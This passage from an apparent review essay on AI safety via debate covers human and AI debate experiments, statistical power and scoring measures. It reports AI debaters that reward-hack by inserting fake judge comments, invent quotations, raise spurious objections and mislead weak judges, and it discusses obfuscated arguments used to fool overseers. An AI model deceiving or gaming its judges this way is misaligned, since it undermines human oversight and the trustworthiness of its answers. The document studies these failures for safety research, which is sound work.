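| Maths, larger model | 43.8% | 63.3% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, smaller model | 34.4% | 52.3% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, larger model | 34.4% | 65.6% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

People who judged the AI's answers did much better than people working alone, and somewhat better than the AI's own answers. Judging critiques helped further in three of the four cases. But accuracy fell at the last level in three of the four, which counts against the claim that each level is easier than the one before. The annotators' confidence reflected little of this drop. With the smaller model's work on English questions, confidence rose slightly at the last level while accuracy fell. Most of these changes amount to only a few questions, so the rises and falls are equally uncertain.

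Wen and colleagues suggest three reasons higher-level critiques might be easier: they direct attention from details to general principles, they build on an existing analysis, and they let people compare two things instead of judging one alone. They didn't test these explanations separately. The pottery example fits the second explanation best.

The researchers compare their method to debate because both follow a line of argument downwards instead of solving every part of a problem. But the branches are replies, as in the 2018 example about Alaska and Bali, and nobody has to break an answer into subclaims. The last reader still sees everything when deciding the original question.

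Nobody in these experiments was told to win with a wrong answer. A critic who wanted to mislead would point away from the weakest step they could find, rather than to it as an honest critic would. The results support the idea that people can make good use of a pointer to a likely mistake. They don't show whether people can recognise a bad pointer from a skilled opponent, or what happens when none of the critics can find the mistake.

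In the test with AI, Wen and colleagues also removed every question that the model always got right or always got wrong. This made sense for their purposes, since critiques are of little use when all the answers are the same. But it left out the questions the model consistently gets wrong, where a person would most need to overrule it.

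## What the designs of these experiments cannot show

Michael and colleagues could review the debates their judges got wrong and count the reasons. Ought published its counts and a list of its own experiment's flaws. Nobody can check the OpenAI debates this way, because neither Barnes and colleagues nor Barnes and Christiano report how many debates took place, how many people judged them or how often the honest debater won.

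Some of the team's findings don't depend on those numbers. One bad debate is enough to show that a set of rules can fail, and the debate about the two pipes shows that an honest debater can be fairly sure an argument is wrong without being able to say where. But the team also wrote that dishonest debaters can "often" build such arguments, and Barnes thought that new rules had fixed the problem of ambiguity. Both claims are about how often something happens, and they rest on the team's impressions.

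Barnes told Filan in 2021 that the team hadn't "robustly experimentally shown" that people can construct obfuscated arguments. They had written several, looked them over and concluded that someone who practised could get good at it. Barnes felt pessimistic herself, but didn't think the team's evidence should necessarily convince other people.

### Trees that outsiders haven't tested

A reader of the December 2020 update asked whether the team had shown its argument trees to other experts to see if they could find the flaw. The reader had noticed that, in the puzzle of the ball on a string, the honest debater gave the probabilities someone would give if they knew only that the conclusion was false and doubted every part equally.

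Barnes replied "Not systematically" and said she would be excited for someone to do it. She added that AI models might be able to use this strategy even if people aren't naturally very good at it.

Researchers could easily run a small version of the test by giving a dozen physicists the tree, telling them that the conclusion is false, and asking which half contains the mistake. About six would be right by guessing. If eleven are right, the flaw is not well hidden from experts, and the debater who missed it may just have needed more practice.

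Running this test would require the trees, which the update links to but doesn't print. Readers have reported that one linked document, about earlier discussions of the problem, was private, and that another link gave a "permission denied" message. It is unclear from their comments whether the trees are still available. Another reader asked if the team would release its questions, arguments and counterclaims as a dataset, and got no reply.

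### Writing the rules and playing the game

The team ran some debates, and if they went wrong, it identified the problem, designed a new rule and started again. It planned to try harder questions, more debates, outside attackers and a bounty once debates were working reliably.

Revising the rules in response to debates is a sensible way to improve them, but the debates that led to a rule can't also show that the rule works. Suppose honest debaters win only half the time under every set of rules, and the team tries each set in three debates. The honest side has a one in eight chance of winning all three. After five sets of rules, there is a 49% chance that at least one set has a perfect record.

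The researchers who wrote the rules also debated under them. Knowing what each rule was supposed to prevent could make them better than a newcomer at getting around it, or less likely to think of something the rule's author had overlooked. But the team was looking for failures, and its main published result was a serious problem with its own method that it couldn't fix. People rarely have a motive to invent that kind of result, so the obfuscation finding deserves more trust than the reports that cross-examination "seems to help".

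The experiments also used a narrow range of questions. Most came from one book, and Barnes and colleagues had only a few they were particularly happy with. Repeating a debate on the same puzzle adds less information than debating a new one. Suppose 60 debates are spread evenly over three puzzles, and the correctness of the judge's decisions has a correlation of 0.2 between debates on the same puzzle. By the standard formula for clustered samples, the 60 debates provide about as much information as 12 or 13 independent ones.

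It is also hard to say which way the choice of subject biases the results. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics she might notice something fishy, because arguments from energy are usually simpler than arguments from forces, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. If other honest debaters are like her, obfuscation could be easier in less familiar subjects than in the ones the team studied.

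Finally, the organisers told one debater to be honest, so the experiments can test whether an honest debater wins, but not whether a debater who only cares about winning would learn to argue honestly. Developers would need the latter to happen in training.

### The adversaries who were supposed to break it

In August 2020, Barnes invited outsiders to argue the dishonest side, and the Alignment Newsletter shared the invitation. Attacks by outsiders could have answered several of these objections, because the attackers would have had no part in writing the rules.

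The plan was for a few volunteers to try out the whole set-up first, since Barnes expected them to find holes unrelated to the debate rules. If the team fixed those holes and the rules still held, the team would probably strengthen the attack, for example by bringing in more people.

Six years later, the announcement still has no results, and there seems to be no separate report of the test. The December 2020 update thanks four people who "took part in many debates", as well as several contractors, but doesn't say whether any of them had answered the invitation or how often they won.

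The team may have seen little point in paying strangers to attack the system, because by December it had found a way to beat the rules on its own. Barnes and Christiano had also become interested in a different approach, in which people judge what an AI system has learned from its data, and they thought machine learning experiments or theory would probably suit it better than human experiments. Still, nobody has published a test of Barnes's August prediction that practised honest debaters should win under those rules.

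### How many debates are enough?

In a 2025 comment on his and Brown-Cohen's post about prover-estimator debate, Irving wrote that the experiments since the original debate paper had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem" of obfuscated arguments. He thought that, as a result, too little experimental work had examined the details.

Barnes replied that she favoured experiments with informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and that she would test whether they get the correct answer with very high reliability. Testing whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin requires many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving agreed that her high standard had distinguished her experiments from some of the later ones.

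The power of an experiment is the chance that it will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers often aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of debates this takes depends enormously on the question:

| What the experiment has to detect | Debates needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| Judges are right 90% of the time, not 50% | about 10 |
| Judges are right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy | about 260 of each |
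| Obfuscation reduces accuracy from 84% to 50%, but occurs in only one debate in 20 | about 7,600 with obfuscation allowed and 7,600 without |
| Obfuscation reduces accuracy from 84% to 50% in every debate | about 30 of each |

The second row uses the accuracy figures from Michael and colleagues. Their judges got about 24 debates wrong, an error rate of 16%, which implies around 150 debates. This small sample helps explain why their result was only just significant.

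The last two rows are hypothetical cases that illustrate Irving's concern. If obfuscation is rare, it lowers overall accuracy by less than two percentage points, and an ordinary comparison of debate with a baseline will miss it. OpenAI offered its honest debaters $30 an hour. At that rate, a one-hour debate with two debaters and a judge would cost $90, so 15,200 such debates would cost about $1.4 million and 60 would cost $5,400. The smaller experiment requires questions that researchers already know allow obfuscation, which is why Irving wanted new datasets as well as more studies with people.

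Barnes's approach is better for finding faults because a few wrong verdicts are reason enough to reconsider the rules, and the researchers have time to work out what happened in each debate.

This design is much less efficient for showing that a method works. A judge who gets 11 debates out of 12 right is clearly doing better than chance, but the 95% confidence interval still includes a true success rate of 62%. Showing with 95% confidence that judges are right at least 90% of the time would take 29 correct verdicts in a row, and showing that they are right at least 99% of the time would take about 300. The OpenAI team set its target above 90%, so showing success would have required more than the ten debates in the table, preferably on different questions.

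### Measuring what a liar stands to gain

Barnes and the researchers who used baselines agreed on measuring how often the judge is right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that this is the wrong measure.

They imagine a method called OpenTrust, in which an AI system gives whatever answer it likes and the judge always believes it. Current models usually try to answer correctly. In their test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the right side on more than 90% of a sample of school maths problems, so this judge would have been right just as often. But the system would have been rewarded equally for a false answer, so training with this judge would give it no reason to be honest.

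Their alternative is the agent score difference, which compares an AI system's score when it argues for the true answer with its score when it argues for the false one. Let *p*<sub>T</sub> be the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after the system has argued for it, and *p*<sub>F</sub> the probability the judge assigns to the false answer after the system has argued for that. The agent score difference is log *p*<sub>T</sub> − log *p*<sub>F</sub>. If a judge believes honest systems with probability 0.8 and lying ones with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29, whereas for OpenTrust it is zero.

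The two probabilities come from different conversations, so they don't have to add up to one. Debate between equally good opponents who write at the same time is an exception, because the judge sees the same transcript whichever debater you are scoring. In that case *p*<sub>F</sub> is 1 − *p*<sub>T</sub>, and the new measure contains the same information as the judge's confidence in the right answer.

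Michael and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of the two measures. Dishonest consultants fooled their judges 40% of the time. Since judges were right in 74% of consultancies overall, honest consultants must have convinced them about 88% of the time. The table uses these percentages as probabilities and adds an invented group of more suspicious judges.

| Method | Honest expert believed | Dishonest expert believed | Judge correct | Agent score difference |
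|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 84% | 16% | 84% | 1.66 |
| Consultancy | 88% | 40% | 74% | 0.79 |
| Consultancy with suspicious judges (invented) | 60% | 12% | 74% | 1.61 |

The two groups of consultancy judges are equally accurate, but the agent score difference is twice as large for the suspicious group, almost matching debate. This is because the score is logarithmic, so the difference depends on the ratio between the rates at which judges believe honest and dishonest consultants. If a consultant instead earned one point for being believed, it would gain 0.48 points on average from being honest with either group.

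When experts argue for each side half the time, the difference between the two rates is twice the judge's accuracy, minus one. For their own results, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues used a version of the score based on squared errors instead of logarithms, which avoids infinite scores. Their formula simplifies to 2(*p*<sub>T</sub> − *p*<sub>F</sub>). When sides are evenly assigned, this score ranks methods in the same order as the average probability judges give to the right answer.

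So the objection to judge accuracy is strongest when the AI system chooses its own answer, as in OpenTrust. It is weaker against the human experiments, because their organisers assigned the sides. The new measure does make it easier to interpret a comparison between debate and a judge who gets no help. Such a judge rewards the system for agreeing with what the judge already thinks, and the measure shows how much honesty that would encourage.

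The OpenAI team worried most that a method could reward honesty well on average and still have one dishonest strategy that nearly always wins. Training would push a system towards that strategy, however badly other lies do. Neither measure addresses this problem, because researchers would have to score the most successful dishonest strategy anyone can find.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also point out that their measure relies on models that convincingly act honest or dishonest when told to, and on questions with known answers. They tried it with an AI judge on only 100 school maths problems. Debate did best, and consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone. Longer debates made no difference, but they note that the problems may have been too easy to reveal one, because in the original theory extra turns help only with harder problems. The same objection applies to most later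 tests of whether more rounds help, because nobody has a reason to go further down an argument tree when one good quotation can settle the question.

### What people can't stand in for

The OpenAI team's trials of cross-examination had to rely on good faith because nobody can copy a person at the moment they make a statement.

Two people also never know exactly the same things, although the theory assumes that the debaters do, or nearly do. When a human debater can't find the error in an opponent's argument, the opponent may know where it is.

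Barnes's debate against herself shows little about how real opponents behave, because she had no one to surprise her. But the honest side couldn't find the flaw despite knowing everything the dishonest side knew, which a debate between two strangers could not have shown as clearly.

The practice a system gets in training is harder to imitate with human debaters. Barnes told Filan that you would have no particular reason to trust the answer from a single debate. The hope is that a system trained on many debates will learn that correct answers win. If debaters stumble on a particular dishonest trick once in a thousand debates, a volunteer who plays 50 has about a 5% chance of finding it. A system that plays a million will find it about a thousand times, and training will reinforce it whenever it works.

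Honest debaters would get better with practice too, so human trials could make debate look either better or worse than it would be with AI. Barnes and colleagues recognised that even rules that survived every human attack might fail against debaters with superhuman skill. Gaining confidence that the rules would hold up seemed to them "a very hard problem".

People often forget the reasoning that led them to a belief, and Barnes suggested that this may be only because remembering it hasn't been especially useful to them. A system that had to defend its beliefs in many debates might learn to keep better track of its reasons, and could then give explanations that a human expert can't. But this was speculation, and she didn't expect a model to remember every piece of data behind a rule of thumb.

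The judges in the experiments were also unusually well behaved, and Barnes said the team had basically assumed that they would follow their instructions. She and Hubinger had considered a debater who drops the subject and tells the judge that they will suffer horribly if they pick the other answer. A contractor arguing about icebergs has little reason to say that, and a judge would have little reason to believe it. Someone judging a very capable AI system might take it more seriously.

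Barnes didn't expect experiments to provide strong assurance that debate is safe. She hoped for arguments that the rules exclude whole classes of dishonest strategies, given how often judges make mistakes and how often a dishonest debater can find those mistakes. Experiments with people can help measure both rates. The physics debates might have provided a first estimate, but the team didn't publish one.

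### Requests for new experiments

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body whose alignment team includes Irving, has since tried to get others to do this work. The team's 2025 agenda was to sketch the argument that a system is safe and turn the gaps into research problems for people in other fields. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* had made a similar request in 2019, for people who know how to design careful experiments.

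In August 2025, UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* invited proposals for experiments with human participants. Among the projects it suggested were:

- small trials to work out how to design such studies;
- an attempt to reproduce the benefits of cross-examination, which Michael and colleagues hadn't used;
- a test of prover-estimator debate with people;
- experiments on whether small changes to a debate can greatly change its outcome.

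UK AISI warned that the cross-examination study would need careful design, because nobody can take a full snapshot of a person's state of mind. The study of small changes could be especially useful because the guarantees for prover-estimator debate depend on stable arguments, and nobody knows how stable arguments are when people judge the pieces.

The same call included the question of how to deal with judges who share a bias. In the 2025 discussion, Irving said a shared bias could make a method fail before debate is involved. If people consistently misjudge the small steps, even checking every step in the tree would give the wrong answer.

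In a companion call, *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, UK AISI asked for a dataset of debate questions on which a dishonest system could successfully use obfuscated arguments. With such a dataset, researchers could run the 30-debate version of the experiment instead of the 7,600-debate one, and could find out whether the problem extends beyond a handful of physics puzzles.

Among the smaller questions in these calls, UK AISI had asked whether it helps to pool several people's judgments, weighted by confidence, and whether it helps to let them talk first. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, pooling helped and discussion didn't.

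The larger requests seem to be unanswered so far. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants from a fund that had grown to £27 million and received more than 800 applications. It describes three of the winning projects, on an AI system that tracks how trustworthy its information is, the economics of incentives for AI, and more predictable training. None is a debate experiment with people.

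In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested prover-estimator debate with trained AI models and found that the models didn't learn the honest behaviour the theory predicts. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, or into play that conveyed no useful information.

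## Whether AI debaters show the same strengths and failures

Language models can now replace the human debaters, and researchers can train them on thousands of debates to see what they learn from winning.

In most of the new experiments, one model, the proposer, answers a question, another, the critic, comments on the answer, and a weaker model reads the whole exchange and judges whether the answer is right. Researchers mostly use maths, programming and logic puzzles because a computer can check the answers. Guan and Hou's trial is the only one here in which the debate continues on one chosen subclaim. The others can show how models argue and judge, but not whether a judge can trust a single path through a large tree.

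### Finding errors, and arguing about them further

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested AI debate on 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. A strong model wrote both the answer and the critique, and a weaker model from the same family judged. The critic could agree or disagree with the answer, and then the proposer and critic exchanged further messages. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its answer with no critic. Unlike the consultants in the human experiments, it always argued for the answer it had reached itself.

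In an updated account, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added maths problems, also with checkable answers and no descent. They score judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. (A judge who approved all of Claude Opus 4.6's answers would be right 60.8% of the time but score only 0.378.)

| Task | Debater and judge | Answer alone | With proposer's defence | With critic's first message | Full debate |
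|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
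| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight rows as successes for debate over an unopposed defence. The judges improved mainly by rejecting more wrong answers. In the three successful pairs of the original study, debate led judges to approve wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, while they rejected right answers about as often as they did with an unopposed defence.

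But the defence sometimes misled the judge, which makes debate look better by comparison. On maths, gpt-oss-20B scored 0.750 from the answer alone, 0.682 with the defence and 0.746 with full debate, so debate only returned the score to roughly where it started. Debate clearly beats judging from the answer alone in at most four rows.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later messages 94–99% of the time.

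Some critics found real errors, such as an input that made a program fail or a grid that didn't fit the proposed rule. But the scores measure only whether the judge's verdict was right. A critic who rejects a wrong answer for a bad reason gets as much credit as one who finds the mistake.

The critics also had no reason to mislead anyone. One commenter thought the set-up sounded more like an elaborate grader than an adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues agreed that it wasn't adversarial.

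Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training method, found further rounds of debate more useful. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500 per question. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, then acted as judge and estimated how likely each solution was to be right. Picking the solution with the highest estimate is an inexpensive way to approximate training, since both favour solutions the judge rates highly.

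The 28 questions covered programming, an easier set of ARC puzzles and mathematical proofs in Lean. All had checkable answers, and none involved descent through the argument tree. On ten of the programming questions, picking the judge's favourite from up to 20 solutions raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and letting the proposer reply to the critic raised accuracy further. Allowing a reply also helped on the puzzles but lowered accuracy on the Lean proofs. Picking the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference.

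These results may be compatible with the ones in the table. Elasky and colleagues' proposers gave one answer each, while Arcadia Alignment picked the answers its judge liked best, including those that had fooled it, so later rounds had more to correct. Arcadia Alignment's judge also had to give a verdict without reasoning first. Still, 28 questions are too few to settle this.

The critics in that experiment couldn't reason privately either. They often claimed to find several flaws, realised they were mistaken, and only then found a real one. By then the judge had good reason to distrust them. An honest person who knows an answer is wrong but has to search for the mistake in public would have the same problem.

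### How able the judge has to be

In 2019, Irving and Askell guessed that debate would help judges above some threshold of ability and hurt those below it. Elasky and colleagues found something similar, although their weaker judges mostly failed to improve rather than getting worse.

In the original five pairs, debate helped when two things were true. The critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, and the judge checked the critic's argument instead of summarising it. To measure checking, the researchers reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the correct verdict. On programming problems, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 82% of these cases when it heard only the proposer's defence, but in 31% after a full debate. For Qwen3-4B, the figure fell from 67% to 53%. The three judges that benefited from debate checked at least 91% of the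 time. (The Mechanical Turk workers who skimmed the physics debates were not so different from the two that didn't.)

Whether a judge gains from debate doesn't depend only on how many problems it can solve. Gemini 3 Flash gained a lot even though it solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, while Qwen3-4B solved 52% of the programming problems and gained nothing. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but a judge can evidently test a specific objection to an answer it could never have found itself, an ability that argument trees depend on.

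With five pairs, it is hard to tell which condition matters more, especially since both failed in the same two. Even the better judges may have trusted the critic too much. In the updated account, Qwen3.5-35B's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the model mostly accepted the critic's opinion without checking it. Part of the drop must come from question difficulty, since critics are wrong more often on harder questions. The high checking rates don't rule out their suspicion, because they cover only correct verdicts.

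People and AI judges can also react differently to the same debates. Carro and colleagues ran short debates about little-known technologies, without a descent through an argument tree. These debates had made people more accurate, and the researchers also showed them to several language models. The researchers had written a true and a false statement for each question, so they knew the answers, but a judge couldn't verify them by calculation.

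GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. People had more room to improve because they started out wrong more often than right.

The researchers also instructed some models to start with a false belief about the subject. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 4% to 20%. Claude may have been following the instruction rather than failing to learn, so I don't take this as evidence that models are slower than people to correct false beliefs.

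Pooling votes helped the human judges but not the AI ones, and seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than three. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much voting can help, as Ought's film-review experiments also suggested. Discussion among copies mostly led the minority to join the majority. But when the seven judges came from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

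### What debaters learn from winning

Training can show directly whether a debater who only wants to win learns to be honest, which the human trials couldn't.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition maths. RLAIF is training in which one AI model rewards another's answers, and reward hacking means earning more reward without doing the task better. One copy of the model, Alice, solved a problem, and another, Bob, argued that the solution was wrong. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each exchange eight times. If it sided with Alice six times, Alice earned a reward of 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. The debates did not descend through an argument tree.

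When Alice trained without Bob, her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, she did this in about 90% of her answers.

With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and it stayed there. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Two percentage points isn't much, but the stability is valuable because a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and has to hope it won't collapse.

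Bob learned both to find errors and to persuade. He pointed out steps that Alice really had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems and almost stopped admitting that Alice was right. Telling him to be an honest broker made no difference by the end of training. In a post about the experiment, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton write that accuracy collapsed in early trials when Bob's critiques could be any length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. The OpenAI team had used tighter limits, but mainly to save the judge's time.

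A similar experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss had more mixed results. It used an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and easier maths problems, again with checkable answers and no descent. The proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to make harsh, spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a longer version, the critic first agreed with the solution and then condemned it on the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. (In 2020, abramdemski had worried about just this kind of last move.)

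Kenton and colleagues also tried a weaker judge, which couldn't reason before answering and had to keep its answer under 50 words. Bob now invented quotations and put his accusations in capitals, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy almost back to its level with the better judge. With the better judge, a reply made no difference. This supports the idea that further rounds help most when a debater is learning to exploit a weak judge. The software that verified quotations in the human reading experiments would have caught the ones Bob invented.

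Next, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she sometimes gave herself away by writing that she was supposed to be wrong. As training went on, she ignored the instruction and solved the problems, because that was the easier way to win. But when they told Bob to mislead the weaker judge, he kept inventing errors throughout training.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton can accept this because they plan to use only Alice's first answer once training ends. They compare Bob to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The OpenAI team had set the stricter goal of debates in which everyone feels that the dishonest side is at a disadvantage. A training method can work without meeting that goal if right answers still win more often than wrong ones, but someone who wants to read one debate and know whom to believe needs it to be met.

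Bob also struggled when the researchers rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth. He could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but he was slow to learn to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect the judge was too stubborn or erratic. The honest side in the debate about the two pipes also knew more than it could show, but its difficulty was finding the error.

This format gives the judge a harder job than an argument tree would. The judge has to decide whether Alice's final answer is right, which it can be even if Bob has found a real flaw in her reasoning. The judge may then need to solve the whole problem, whereas in a descent it would only have to rule on the flaw. Making Alice number her steps without an opponent didn't help. Her accuracy peaked lower and fell quickly.

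### A trial with a real descent

Guan and Hou trained small Llama models, with one, three and eight billion parameters, to play the prover-estimator game. They used reading questions from QuALITY, the collection that Parrish and colleagues had used with people. Each question has a known answer, but the subclaims don't, so larger AI models judged whether they were true.

The prover had to split the claim that an answer was correct into subclaims, and the estimator had to give each one a probability. A larger model judged the leaf claim several times, and the majority verdict counted.

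For each subclaim, the estimator lost (*y* − *p*)<sup>2</sup> points, where *p* is its probability and *y* is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false. An estimator that always answers 50% loses 0.25 points per subclaim. One that is 90% confident in its guesses loses 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, so it does better than always answering 50% only if it is right more than 70% of the time. In the main run, the estimator was right about 60% of the time. At that accuracy, the best confidence level is 60%, which gives an average loss of 0.24, hardly better than always answering 50%.

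In a sample debate, the estimates stayed near 50%. Under prover-estimator rules, that is a good response to claims neither side can settle. But this estimator had access to the whole story and still couldn't determine whether the claims were true.

The prover should have earned points by finding the estimator's mistakes, but the verdicts on the subclaims were so erratic that its rewards had little to do with being right. Its average reward stayed near or below zero, and its behaviour hardly changed during training. Guan and Hou also updated it only once every five rounds, which gave it at most 20 chances to learn in a 100-round run.

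The trees were poor. In the sample debate, the first subclaim didn't properly represent the original claim, and the leaf had little to do with the subclaim above it, so even a perfect ruling on the leaf would have revealed nothing about the answer. The rewards didn't directly penalise these mismatches, and Guan and Hou don't mention the consistency check that Brown-Cohen and Irving include in every round.

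Guan and Hou conclude that training can fail to find honesty even when it is the best strategy in theory. Barnes and colleagues similarly worried that AI systems might never become honest enough to win. But Guan and Hou also call the failure structural rather than a result of scale, and I don't think their evidence supports that. Their small models could barely split a claim into sensible parts, and the eight-billion-parameter version needed four days for 120 rounds. Their claim that the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses is also hard to reconcile with how little the prover changed.

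They describe a comparison in which a challenger picks the subclaim to attack, as in the older recursive debates, but report no results for it. That comparison would have been the closest AI equivalent of the OpenAI physics debates.

### What has recurred since the human trials

There still seems to be no published test in which language models deliberately build obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou kept their trees shallow and didn't include arguments with hidden flaws. Arcadia Alignment plans to study rules that reward debaters for splitting problems into simpler claims, which may bring such a test closer.

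Short debates about maths or code can't provide the missing evidence, because a critic can read the entire solution to a competition problem and often solve the problem independently. That isn't possible with the arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano.

Several other findings from human debates have recurred with AI debaters. Debaters bluff when it can win them the debate, as when contractors avoided questions about icebergs and models invented quotations. Careless judges get little from a debate. A correct ruling on a leaf is useless if the subclaims don't support the claim above them, as some of Ought's film review trees had already shown. Draws may be a problem for models too, since Kenton and colleagues found that early versions of their game that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic.

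Free-text debate was unreliable in the OpenAI team's experiments with human debaters, even when the judges were patient. AI debaters haven't clearly shown the same problem, and their unstructured exchanges often helped AI judges on maths, code and puzzles. These results are mostly compatible, because the OpenAI team had expected debate to work for mathematics. Nobody has yet run the AI debates on conceptual physics puzzles like the one about the ice cube.

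The OpenAI team's remedies are also untested with AI debaters. None of these experiments penalized a debater for choosing which path the debate took or let a debater cross-examine an earlier copy of its opponent.
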